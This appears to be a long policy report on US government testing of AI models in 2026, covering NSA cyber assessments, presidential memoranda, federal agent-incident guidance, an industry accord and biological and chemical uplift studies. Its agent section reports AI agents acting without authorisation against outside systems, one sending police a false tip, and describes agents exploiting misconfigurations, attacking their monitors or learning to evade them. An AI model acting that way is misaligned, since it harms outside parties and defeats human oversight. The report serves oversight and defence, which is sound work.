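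The NSA was already using versions of Mythos experimentally. Officials had told the New York Times that the agency was using the model to test the defences of American military networks, and studying how well the model could find weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. This work gives the agency an unusually realistic idea of what a model can do. It also means the NSA wants these models for its own operations while it decides whether they are dangerous enough to be covered.

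The voluntary scheme was only part of federal policy, as Anthropic's other dealings with the government that year show. In February, after a dispute over military uses of its models, Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Secretary of War moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, and a judge temporarily blocked parts of the government's action. The NSA had exceptions that let it keep working with the company.

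On 12 June, ten days after the executive order, Commerce reportedly put export controls on two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It lifted them on 30 June, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026). Parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 during the dispute. Commerce no longer led cyber testing, but it still had a legal power over AI models that the NSA lacked, and its use of that power interfered with the NSA's work.

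### Memorandum 25 and its replacement

On 5 June, three days after the executive order, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which replaced Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 "and associated guidance". This ended the division of testing set in October 2024, under which Commerce led unclassified tests of commercial models while the NSA and NNSA ran classified ones.

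Trump addressed NSPM-11 to the secretaries of War, Energy, Homeland Security, State and the Treasury, among others, but not to the commerce secretary. He did address the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) to Commerce the same month, so presidential memoranda on national security don't routinely leave the department out. The omission fits NSPM-11's subject, which is mostly how the military and intelligence agencies should use AI. But Biden had covered both that subject and the testing of commercial models for misuse in one document, and Trump's replacement has no section on such testing.

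It does order a lot of other work:

| Product | Who prepares it | Due |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Policy for governing AI in national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems and OMB | 3 September 2026 |
| Classified annex | Not specified | 3 September |
| Roadmap for secure computing facilities, including an AI test range | Science adviser and OMB, with Defense, Energy, the intelligence director and the NSA | 3 September |
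| Partnerships to help companies protect their models | Defense, Energy, the intelligence director and the NSA | 3 October |
| Joint strategy for AI risk management | Intelligence director, Defense and the NSA | 3 October |
| Standard TEVV methods | Defense, through the NSA, and the intelligence director | 3 October |

An agency could meet every deadline without publishing anything, as happened with the framework for covered models in August. The annex is meant to be secret. White House officials will review the joint strategy and the TEVV methods before any publication, and the memorandum calls for publishing the methods only "where appropriate".

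The joint strategy is meant to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the government's most critical AI systems, a narrower aim than addressing the risks in Biden's memorandum. It would cover a foreign spy who tampers with a military model, for example, but not a chemist who asks a commercial chatbot for help. Energy, Homeland Security and the Treasury have a say in the strategy, and the NSA helps to write it because its director is also the "National Manager" for the security of the government's most sensitive systems.

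The planned partnerships come closer to testing commercial models. Agencies may hold joint red-teaming exercises with willing companies, share intelligence about threats and help vet employees. One aim is to stop "malicious distillation", in which a rival trains its own model on large numbers of answers from someone else's model. The agencies are to run this work through the NSA's AI Security Center, which was responsible for classified cyber tests under Biden.

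White House policy also requires agencies, as far as the law allows, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's principles. Agencies can make exceptions of up to a year, including for "test and evaluation arrangements". The government could therefore stop buying a company's models but keep testing them, if the company was still willing to cooperate.

In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC argued that Trump's memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties. A separate framework issued with Biden's memorandum had banned some government uses of AI. Trump's memorandum orders a new governance policy within 90 days but does not list any banned uses.

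### What NNSA's nuclear lead rests on

Biden's memorandum was the clearest written basis for NNSA's lead on nuclear and radiological risks. NSPM-11 doesn't mention NNSA or the testing of AI models for nuclear risks. It directs the Energy Department to develop AI for national security missions, which is separate from the department's work testing other developers' models.

NNSA can still test models. Trump's memorandum leaves departments' legal authority in place, and Congress gave NNSA its responsibilities for nuclear weapons and non-proliferation by statute. The Atomic Energy Act still protects Restricted Data, so CAISI's uncleared staff can't write or hold the answer key for a test of weapon design. NNSA can also keep working with any developer that agrees, as it did with Anthropic before Biden signed anything, and CAISI's new agreements give it another way to get access to developers'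 models.

However, several duties lapsed. NNSA no longer had to finish a first evaluation within 30 days of receiving a model, or report to the president every year on nuclear risks from AI. Other agencies no longer had to send their safety test results to Commerce within 30 days. The plan for classified tests for chemical and biological weapons, which had never had a lead agency, lost its presidential backing. CAISI kept its part in the unclassified tests for those weapons because that role came from Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan, neither of which Trump withdrew.

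So the public basis for NNSA's lead is now its general legal responsibilities, its expertise and the other agencies' acceptance. That may be enough, since no other agency is known to want the job. But the secrecy law only explains why Commerce can't do it alone. The Defense Department also has people cleared for nuclear secrets, and nothing public would stop it from running its own tests and reaching a different conclusion. The classified annex could also contain a new assignment that outsiders can't see.

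Funding for testing is less certain than the authority to do it. A laboratory director who has to choose between testing a new model and another urgent project can no longer cite a presidential deadline. A company that receives two conflicting opinions about its model's nuclear knowledge also no longer has a published order establishing whose opinion counts.

### One agency sets the standard and applies it

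The NSA helps write the benchmark, its director determines what counts as a covered model, and the government has a say in who receives such a model early. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, objected to an intelligence agency having all these roles while the benchmark stays secret. Even a developer might not learn its own model's result if its staff lacked clearance, and smaller companies, academics and journalists couldn't find out whether the agency applied the threshold consistently.

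She added that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives the Government Accountability Office no role. She is right, but the order leaves Congress's existing powers in place. The intelligence committees can question the NSA in secret, and Himes's interest in the subject suggests that they would. But members can't easily judge the quality of a hacking benchmark without technical advisers who are independent of the NSA.

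Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology think tank, made a different complaint: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." Breaking Defense likewise found that developers couldn't opt out of the NSA's assessment. This matters less for an unreleased closed model, because the agency normally needs the developer's cooperation to test it. Once the model is on sale, the NSA can test it as an ordinary customer and then decide that it is covered.

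The order attaches no penalty to that label. A company might still suffer if customers took the label as a warning or officials used it to justify export controls. Tom's Hardware reported that Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute feared the government could also use its say over trusted partners against companies in conflict with the administration. That fear is reasonable given Anthropic's experience this year, but there is no public evidence that the NSA has used the scheme this way.

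A hypothetical example shows why it matters that outsiders can't check the result. Suppose the benchmark has 100 separate hacking tasks and a model becomes covered if it solves at least 60. A model that would solve 57% of such tasks in the long run will still reach 60 about three times in ten by luck. Better software around the model might raise its score by several more points, as Mozilla's experience with harnesses suggests. A developer that could see the test conditions, and not only the verdict, could ask for a second run or point out a broken task.

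There is still a serious case for a single cleared assessor. Cyber experts at the NSA know which targets matter and how foreign services attack them, and they can use this knowledge without first removing the secrets for uncleared colleagues. A single assessor also means one threshold and fewer copies of a valuable model to steal. It saves time too. Under Biden's memorandum, a model might have gone from Commerce to the NSA and then to NNSA, with new paperwork at each step, which is hard to fit into 30 days. Congress also knows whose decision it was if something goes wrong.

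Most of these advantages come from having one agency run the tests, and don't require that agency to also set the threshold, judge its own methods and use the model for spying. NNSA also writes and marks its own tests, but the law leaves few alternatives in nuclear testing. Independent experts can check far more in cyber, and UK AISI published its own results on Mythos. The NSA could keep its most sensitive tasks secret while CAISI ran a public set, and a large gap between the two scores would be a reason to investigate.

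A second body with security clearance could also repeat a sample of the NSA's tests, and some have proposed federally funded research centres for the job. Trump's order leaves room for both ideas. It lets agencies share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and it requires the agencies that maintain the benchmark to consult NIST. But it doesn't oblige the NSA to accept corrections from developers, researchers or NIST.

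## September to December 2026: agent incidents and direction from the White House

Executive Order 14409, which moved cyber testing towards the NSA in June 2026, dealt with how AI models could help hackers. Over the following months, AI companies disclosed that their own agents had entered outside computer systems, or contacted outside organisations, although nobody had told them to.

Between July and October, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed unauthorised actions by their agents. The actions involved Hugging Face (a company that hosts AI models for developers), a security vendor, the Australian government's Medicare portal and US State Department forms, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* The Associated Press reported that one agent sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Anthropic mostly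 blamed the software and procedures around its models. Anthropic had told the models that they were in an offline simulation, but a misunderstanding with its testing partner left them connected to the internet.

The agencies' usual misuse test is little help in assessing such cases, because they involve no attacker. No agency was clearly responsible for the problem either, since Lutnick had left "system autonomy" off the Commerce centre's task list in 2025. Testing had also become a source of danger.

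### Ten practices for training and testing agents

On 16 October the Commerce centre (by then CAISSI), the NSA and CISA responded with joint, voluntary guidance. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. CISA particularly had in mind unreleased agents "with reduced safeguards", according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

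Developers give that kind of model to government testers, so the advice is as relevant to the agencies as to the companies. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reported that CAISSI drew partly on its own experience of running secure tests. A group from NIST's AI consortium also commented on the document.

| Stage | Practice | Some of the advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
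| Prepare | 1. Technical controls | Give an agent only the access its task needs, and route its network traffic through a monitored gateway |
| Prepare | 2. Readiness of staff | Hold drills, and start a training run or test only if senior leaders accept the risk |
| Detect | 3. Watch for unexpected activity | Monitor the agent's steps and reasoning, the software around it and the network |
| Detect | 4. Check and protect the monitors | Keep agents away from logs, and red-team the monitors |
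| Respond | 5. Collect evidence | Keep model weights, logs and the actions that the controls rejected |
| Respond | 6. Shut down the activity | Stop the agent, pause similar ones and cancel any passwords it obtained |
| Recover | 7. Verify containment | Replay the incident to see whether the new controls would catch it |
| Report | 8. Work with affected parties | Tell everyone whose systems the agent entered, even if they were not its final target |
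| Report | 9. Notify the government | Meet legal duties, then volunteer further details to CAISSI and the NSA |
| Report | 10. Inform the public | Share details where appropriate, as early as feasible |

Much of this advice is ordinary computer security. The less familiar part treats the agent as a capable opponent that already has access to the system. Operators should expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities", and should assume that an agent's output may contain an attack on the program monitoring it. When a company uses an AI model to help investigate an incident, people should verify the key facts, and a model from a different family should cross-check them.

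National Law Review (2026) also describes the agencies' advice on "training-safe recovery", for incidents that happen while a model is still learning. If a developer penalises a model each time a monitor catches it leaving its assigned task, the model may learn to stay on task, or to leave it without alerting the monitor. The agencies want companies to design recovery so that further training neither reinforces the original behaviour nor makes it harder to detect.

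The advice to record every step also addresses a weakness in existing tests. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who has studied agent evaluations, told the Associated Press that earlier methods checked only the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. An agent could make a serious mistake along the way and still pass. The hacking challenges that government testers use would have the same weakness if testers looked only at the share solved, because an agent that left the test network to find an answer would get full credit.

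The Energy Department is not among the guidance's three named authors, although its Genesis Mission is meant to let AI agents run experiments in automated laboratories. One of the agencies' examples of a control incident is an agent operating physical equipment without authorisation. If an agent misbehaved in an Energy Department laboratory, the guidance's practices would be a sensible starting point, but they were not written mainly for laboratory equipment.

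### Why a control incident is not a cybersecurity incident

The agencies call the new kind of event an "SI control incident", using the administration's term for AI. It occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the rules or safeguards an operator uses to define a task or keep people in charge. An event can qualify even if it harms nobody outside the company. A control near-miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but didn't become one.

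Section 3552 of title 44 of the US Code already defines a cybersecurity incident as an event that jeopardises information or a computer system without lawful authority, or that violates or imminently threatens to violate the law, security policies or acceptable-use policies. According to NIST, NSA and CISA, the computer system is the target of a cybersecurity incident and the source of a control incident. One event can be both, as these hypothetical cases show.

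| Case | Control incident? | Cybersecurity incident? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An agent leaves its test and breaks into a supplier's server | Yes | Yes |
| An agent makes a large payment that its operator had not authorised | Yes | Not necessarily |
| A stranger's email hijacks an agent, which then steals passwords | No | Yes |
| Staff find and close an open internet connection before an agent uses it | No, but probably a near-miss | Possibly, if the threat was imminent |

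The boundary is less clear than the terms "source" and "target" suggest, because the second half of the legal definition is broad. That half might cover an agent that ignores its operator's security policy, even if the agent causes no damage.

The term "control incident" comes from a voluntary document and has no basis in statute. A company that must report a break-in to CISA still has to do so when its own agent is responsible. But if the agent escapes supervision without causing an event that a law covers, the guidance does not require the company to tell anyone. The agencies ask for a voluntary report that explains the agent's unsanctioned actions as well as any damage to computers.

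The NSA's press release describes control incidents more narrowly than the joint guidance does, as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent (NSA, 2026). An agent that switched off its monitor in an isolated laboratory would count under the joint guidance, but a reader of the press release might conclude that it didn't. The wider definition is more useful because the agencies want to hear about minor events before a serious one happens.

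TechRadar's article, by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, makes two objections to the guidance. One is that the definition leaves out agent hijacking. The agencies treat a hijacked agent's actions as "instructed" because somebody directed the agent, even if it wasn't the operator. That distinction makes sense for classifying the cause of an incident, since the remedies differ. But when an agent misbehaves, its operator may not know at first whether an attacker was involved. The operator would have to contain the agent and save the evidence before classifying the incident.

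The other objection is that the agencies wrote for AI developers and left out the victims. This is partly unfair, because the agencies ask developers to notify affected parties, share timelines and transcripts with them, and set up a channel for outsiders to report incidents. Mitiga has a commercial interest in the subject, but the guidance does give a hospital or the operator of a government website little help in recognising an intruding agent from its own records.

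Although the practices are voluntary, National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for whether a company behaved reasonably. It also expects the new definitions to appear in contracts and insurance questionnaires. A company sued by someone its agent harmed might then have to explain why it ignored the federal government's advice. The company would also have to reconcile the advice to keep detailed logs with its promises to limit the personal data it stores.

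NIST also plans to change its general guidance on computer incidents. Nelson (2026) told a NIST workshop in May, in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, that the guidance covers AI as a victim or target of an attack. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reported that the agency is considering one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and a second on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. Workshop participants warned that agents may fail faster than human responders can react, which is one reason for the October advice to automate shutdowns.

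### The White House Accord and its auditors

The White House had chosen a different way to supervise developers two weeks before the guidance appeared. On 29 September, Trump signed a one-page accord with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. According to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026), he unveiled it alongside the order that renamed AI, while Vice President JD Vance praised working with companies instead of regulating them.

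Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks* describes four layers of oversight. Each company sets up controls over its models during training and use, and an internal team checks that the controls work. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses them, and an independent committee of the company's board receives both sets of findings. The controls cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and other risks, and should also stop models from entering computer systems in unintended ways.

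None of the four layers involves a government tester. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology non-profit, asked the Associated Press what role government testing has if companies are also building internal evaluation teams and hiring outside ones. One possible answer is that an auditor can check whether a company follows its own procedures, while the NSA or NNSA can compare a model's abilities with secret information about real threats. But the accord doesn't divide the work that way, and companies can limit an outside evaluator's access or stop using the evaluator.

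The list of signatories also differs from the list of companies with public testing agreements. Microsoft agreed in May to let the Commerce centre test its models. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reported that Microsoft's chief executive attended the White House meeting but did not sign the accord. Meta and Nvidia signed it but were not among the five developers whose agreements with the centre were public in May.

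Trump called the accord "morally binding". It has no legal force, although the signatories said its measures could later become law. On 3 December administration officials met the six companies to discuss how to carry it out, and the White House announced some dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

| Date | What the companies agreed |
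| --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for putting controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to have the board committee meet to review compliance |

An auditor who starts in December may therefore begin work a month before the company must have minimum standards to audit against. The standards are also internal to each company, so the six companies could keep the same promise in six different ways. Callahan of Homeland Security had described this weakness of self-regulation in 2024. However, the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, which could reduce the problem.

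At the December meeting, the White House also repeated its assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies about cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret, "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The NSA is the most likely source, since codes are its oldest speciality, but the statement as reported doesn't name the agency. The White House didn't give outsiders the evidence for the assessment.

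### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. The other named leaders are:

- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer
- Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, which sets rules for the civil service

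They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). The Force will also include Vance and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). It has 120 days to produce a report, so the report is due around 1 February 2027.

Neither Energy nor Homeland Security has a named leader on the Force. Both departments keep their legal responsibilities, and the Force can still consult them. But Trump told the Force to coordinate the government's contact with infrastructure owners, which is CISA's daily work, so a power company worried about AI can now contact either the Force or CISA.

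The choice of leaders continues a shift that began in the spring, when the national cyber director proposed a testing centre inside Clayton's office. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center told the Associated Press that appointing Clayton and Michael frames model safety as a national security matter, which favours secrecy and executive discretion over consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Ferguson's presence is some evidence against this, since consumer protection is part of his agency's job. Toh's concern about secrecy still applies, because the officials with the most relevant technical information come from the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies.

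Trump described the Force's purpose mainly as keeping America ahead. He didn't ask it to test models in the quotation printed in Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026). He separately commissioned a report on AI's risks from his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The council's members include David Sacks, who had wanted the NSA to test only large advances in cyber capability.

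On 13 October the Justice Department set up a task force to coordinate its investigations and lawsuits involving AI, recommend priorities, write guidance on prosecutions and deal with the Super Intelligence Force. It announced this on 5 November. When the task force asks, prosecutors are to notify it before they open an investigation or bring charges, which could slow their work, according to National Law Review (2026). The FBI and the department's National Security Division have representatives on the task force.

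The task force has no role in testing models, but its lawyers may have to decide who is responsible for what an agent does. The department's memorandum focuses on misuse by foreign states, criminal organisations, and people or companies that break the law. An agent that enters a network on its own initiative is harder to fit into these categories, because American hacking law generally depends on what a person intended. If a company ignored repeated warnings about its agent, a civil case might be easier to bring than a criminal one.

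The Pentagon's AI office, which became the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November, gained no known authority over commercial models with its new name.

### The Commerce centre without a permanent director

While the White House added new bodies, the Commerce centre struggled to keep a director. Chris Fall, who had replaced Collin Burns in the spring, resigned after a few months. The head of NIST, a large standards agency, has since also served as acting director, so the centre has nobody whose main job is to defend its staff, negotiate with developers or argue for its budget.

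That budget was still $10 million a year in November, about an eighth of what the British government gives UK AISI. OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. OpenAI is not a neutral advocate, because the centre tests its models, but a centre with few staff can also delay a company that wants a government assessment before a release.

The Associated Press reported that the centre had also stopped publishing its research. Congress began asking in August why the public reports on models had ended. The July evaluation of GLM-5.2 did not lead to a return to regular reports. The centre still put its name to the October guidance and worked with Scale AI on DualChem, but it no longer published the kind of report that lets a buyer or a scientist see how the government judged a particular model.

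Then two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's leaders to report informally to one of its offices. Both spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre and pointed instead to the Force and the advisers' report.

Critics fear that officials could soften or suppress findings on serious risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants nonpartisan or bipartisan technical experts to make such policy. The lack of a formal reporting line adds to the worry, because one would at least show who had seen a result before publication and who had the right to change it.

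No public evidence shows that anyone has altered a finding. The new arrangement also can't fully explain why the reports stopped, because Congress was already asking about the stoppage in August, well before the Associated Press described the arrangement as recent. The White House had reportedly told the centre in June to pause its reports, so it could already influence publication without an extra reporting line. But without the reports, the critics' fear is harder to test. When the centre published its DeepSeek evaluation, outsiders could compare the scores with Lutnick's claims about them and see that he had exaggerated.

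Others reply that a small office gains from being close to the president, which might bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. This argument has some merit, since a director who could call the White House might have secured the centre a role in the June cyber scheme.

Money is a weaker argument, because Congress sets the budget. The president can ask for more, but Democrats won control of both chambers in the November elections, and they may hesitate to fund an office that seems to answer to Trump's staff. Published reports would probably do more to win the centre their support, and Senator Budd's letter suggests that some Republicans would welcome the reports too.

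### The defence act for fiscal 2027

Congress could give some of this work a firmer legal basis through the annual defence authorisation act. The House passed its version for fiscal 2027 on 22 July. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reported that the bill would create a programme to identify, track, analyse and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Defense Department. The programme would cover systems in development, testing and use.

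If the House bill became law, the Pentagon would have to keep track of its own AI failures, while commercial developers could still decide whether to report a control incident to CAISSI. The bill would also speed up the approval of new models for the department's AI platforms, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. Unless the incident records influence later approvals, the department might approve models faster than it learns from their faults.

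The version the Senate committee approved in June has different priorities. It would set up a department-wide system for using AI agents and create an under secretary for cyber, information and networks, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. More agents in military networks would make an incident programme more useful, so negotiators have a reason to combine the two versions.

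They may not get the chance this year. In July Senate Democrats blocked debate on the bill, citing military action against Iran and the level of spending. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported that in mid-November the chambers still had to negotiate a final text. Senator Tim Kaine, a Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, expected Congress to settle the act and the defence budget at the same time, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*.

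The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026) reports that in early December negotiators were discussing a temporary spending bill that would postpone the budget until late March. Unpassed bills lapse when the new Congress begins on 3 January. If the defence act waits for the budget, the House will have to pass its incident programme again, this time under a Democratic majority.

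## Universities and research centres in government testing, 2023 to 2026

Many of the people best able to judge an AI model work outside the government, so the Commerce testing centre and the security agencies also rely on universities and independent research centres. How researchers join the work largely determines what they may see and who controls the results.

| Route | Case | What the outsiders can see | Who controls the result |
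| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commissioned study | National Academies on AI and biology, 2025 | Published research and expert testimony | The Academies, which published it |
| Consortium | NIST's AI consortium, guidance of October 2026 | Drafts | NIST |
| FFRDC or national laboratory | Los Alamos trial with novices, 2025 | A company's models, and secrets if the staff are cleared | The laboratory and its sponsor |
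| Cooperative research agreement | DualChem, 2026 | The test they help to build | The partners, under their agreement |
| Grant | National Science Foundation awards | Mostly public models | Usually the university |
| Secondment | Stanford's Rob Reich at the AI Safety Institute, 2024 | Whatever the post and any clearance allow | The agency |
| Talent reserve | Ordered by NSPM-11, June 2026 | Not specified | Not specified |

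A consortium is the easiest testing arrangement for a university to join. NIST announced one in February 2024 with more than 200 companies, universities and other organisations. Members advise on methods and comment on drafts, but membership alone doesn't entitle academics to test unreleased models.

Researchers can also answer NIST's public requests for advice without joining anything. CSET, a Georgetown University centre that studies technology and security, answered one about AI models built for chemistry and biology. It warned that evaluators can easily mistake success at one task for a broader ability. It also pointed out that existing question sets on dangerous chemistry and biology were meant for chatbots, not the specialised models NIST had asked about.

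FFRDCs have much closer ties to the government. Twelve agencies sponsor 42 FFRDCs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, and each center has a long-term relationship with its sponsor. Universities run several, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, and the University of California is one of three partners that run Los Alamos.

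### The National Academies' study

Biden told the Defense Department to commission a study of AI and biological risk. The National Academies, a private institution chartered by Congress in 1863, published it in 2025 as *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*. The department and the Academies paid for it jointly.

Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, and Lynda Stuart of the University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design led the 12-member committee. Most members came from universities, and others worked for companies such as Microsoft or for an Energy Department genome institute. Nine outsiders, including a Los Alamos scientist, reviewed the draft.

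The committee read the scientific literature and questioned experts, partly at three public meetings between August and October 2024, but ran no experiments. Because it saw no classified information, its members didn't need clearances, and one of them worked at a university in Ireland. For the same reason, the committee couldn't say which hostile groups might want to use AI for a biological attack, and it did not call its report a threat assessment.

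The National Academies also limited the study to tools trained on biological data, such as DNA and protein sequences. The study left out general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which the Commerce centre was testing at the time. The committee asked how much uplift the biological tools gave, and called this uplift ∆AI.

| Harmful use | What the committee found in March 2025 |
| --- | --- |
| Designing a toxin or another simple molecule | Existing tools could do this, but the harm would probably be local |
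| Making a known pathogen more virulent | Tools might predict a few relevant features, but they lacked data and couldn't model the biology well |
| Designing a new virus from scratch | No tool could do this, and no known dataset could train one to |

AI helped most with ideas and designs. People still had to make and test the organism, which the committee considered a major barrier, although automated laboratories might lower it. The committee also warned that existing tools could design toxins that might get past the screening of DNA orders.

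Because these findings would soon be out of date, the National Academies recommended that the Defense Department and the AI Safety Institute adopt an "if-then" strategy. The agencies would watch for particular datasets and AI abilities, each of which would trigger a further check. For example, if someone collected good data linking viral sequences to virulence, the agencies would test whether AI models could predict virulence. If a model could predictably generate a new virus able to reproduce, they would assess the risk of its use in weapons.

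The Academies named events that an agency could watch for, which was more useful than a simple verdict. Homeland Security had found in 2024 that AI had "not yet" made an attack easier, without indicating what would change that. Because a biological model needs suitable data before anyone can train it, the availability of that data can give some warning.

### What changed after the study

One of those events may have happened six months later. On 17 September 2025, researchers reported using two AI models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, to generate complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. According to Science News' *AI generated its first working genome*, some of the new viruses outperformed a well-studied natural strain in the laboratory, and a mixture stopped virus-resistant *E. coli* from growing. Brian Hie, who had written the Academies committee's background paper on AI models,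 led the research.

The researchers generated thousands of designs, made nearly 300 of them and found 16 that worked. They used a natural phage, ΦX174, as a template, so the models didn't design a virus entirely from scratch. ΦX174 is also tiny, with about 5,400 letters of genetic code compared with about 30,000 for the virus that causes COVID-19. But the 16 were unlike any known natural phage and could reproduce, so the committee's "no tool" finding is out of date, at least for very simple viruses.

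Whether the result met the "predictably" requirement in the Academies' trigger is debatable. Only about one design in 20 worked, and researchers had to make and test the designs to find out which. This supports the committee's view that laboratory work is a barrier, although a 5% success rate is good enough for a team that can make 300 genomes.

Evo's developers left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. Scientific American reported in August 2026 that Inglesby and Hanke, of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, called this commendable but argued that someone could partly undo it by training the model further on pathogen data. They said it was an open question how easy that would be. They wanted new oversight from bodies such as the National Institutes of Health and the World Health Organization.

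Evidence about real users has come mostly from companies. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic described people who had bypassed its biological safeguards, including regional access blocks. Anthropic said these people were working scientists, and it did not claim that they meant harm. An agency that counted every bypass as an attempted attack would therefore overstate the danger.

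### Novices in a real laboratory

The Academies' study didn't cover chatbots, so it couldn't determine whether one helps a beginner. Los Alamos National Laboratory studied that question directly in a trial with OpenAI, which supplied the models and explained how they worked. The laboratory says it designed the experiment and provided the biologists.

In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked laboratory employees to put a supplied piece of DNA into *E. coli*, make the bacteria produce the small protein insulin, and use a machine to confirm that it was there. None of the employees had done this kind of work before. Some could use an AI reasoning model, while a control group had only the internet. Because the protein was insulin, the experiment tested general skills without bringing anyone closer to a weapon.

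Los Alamos concluded that AI can raise novices' skills in ways that could be used for good or harm. The trial was a pilot, so it is better evidence of how to run such an experiment than of the size of the effect. People who work at a national laboratory, even in other jobs, may be better than most at following a technical procedure. Because the researchers supplied the DNA, the trial didn't test whether a novice could obtain it. In *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a University of Virginia commentator welcomed the experiment because most discussion of AI in biology still treats uplift as a score on a benchmark.

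The research group Active Site ran a much larger trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks, half of them used only the internet and half also used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The main measure was whether a participant completed all the core tasks needed to make a virus from scratch. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that the models gave no statistically significant advantage on this measure, although the group with AI did better on 16 of 17 smaller parts of the work.

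A trial of this size could easily miss a real effect. Suppose 10% of the internet group would complete every task. With about 76 people in each group, the models would have to raise that share to about 27% for the trial to have a four in five chance of detecting the difference. An increase from 10% to 15% would matter to a security agency, but the trial would probably have missed it. The 16 better results out of 17 are suggestive, but the same people produced all 17, so the results aren't independent.

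Novices gained far more from AI models when the tasks were on a screen. Scale AI studied how well novices answered biology questions with possible harmful uses, working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and researchers from Oxford and the University of California, Berkeley. Novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only internet search, and they beat trained experts on several benchmarks. The models' refusals didn't seem to hinder the novices much.

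The two results are compatible because a model can give a beginner an expert's answer but can't hold the pipette or notice that the cells in a dish look unhealthy. A government that relied only on written tests would therefore overestimate the danger from novices. But Active Site used models from mid-2025, and later models may be better at guiding someone through lab work, so its finding offers no reassurance about the models of late 2026.

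### DualChem, a test built with a company

The Commerce centre worked with a company, Scale AI, on its chemistry test, DualChem. It announced a cooperative research and development agreement with Scale in February 2025, and DualChem was the first benchmark produced under it. Federal law lets a government laboratory contribute staff, equipment and knowledge to such an agreement, but not money. Scale asked which national security subject to start with, and the government chose chemistry.

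According to FedScoop, earlier benchmarks mostly used openly harmful requests, whereas DualChem's 600 questions are ambiguous. Madhu Sehwag, Scale's research lead, gave the example of asking how to synthesise a protein, which a chemist could use for a beneficial or harmful material.

Sehwag was most surprised that the roughly 30 models usually answered even after recognising a question as dual-use. Her team expected a model to refuse more often when it rated a question as high in risk and low in benefit, but found no such relationship. Hypothetically, a model might answer 80% of the questions it rated risky and of little benefit, and also 80% of those it rated safe and useful.

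That is more worrying than the high rate of answers alone. The questions are ambiguous, so a model that answers most of them may be serving honest chemists well. But if its assessment of the risk doesn't affect what it does, making it better at spotting danger won't make it safer. The models' severity ratings also differed a lot from the experts', so a developer would need to improve the ratings and make the refusals follow them.

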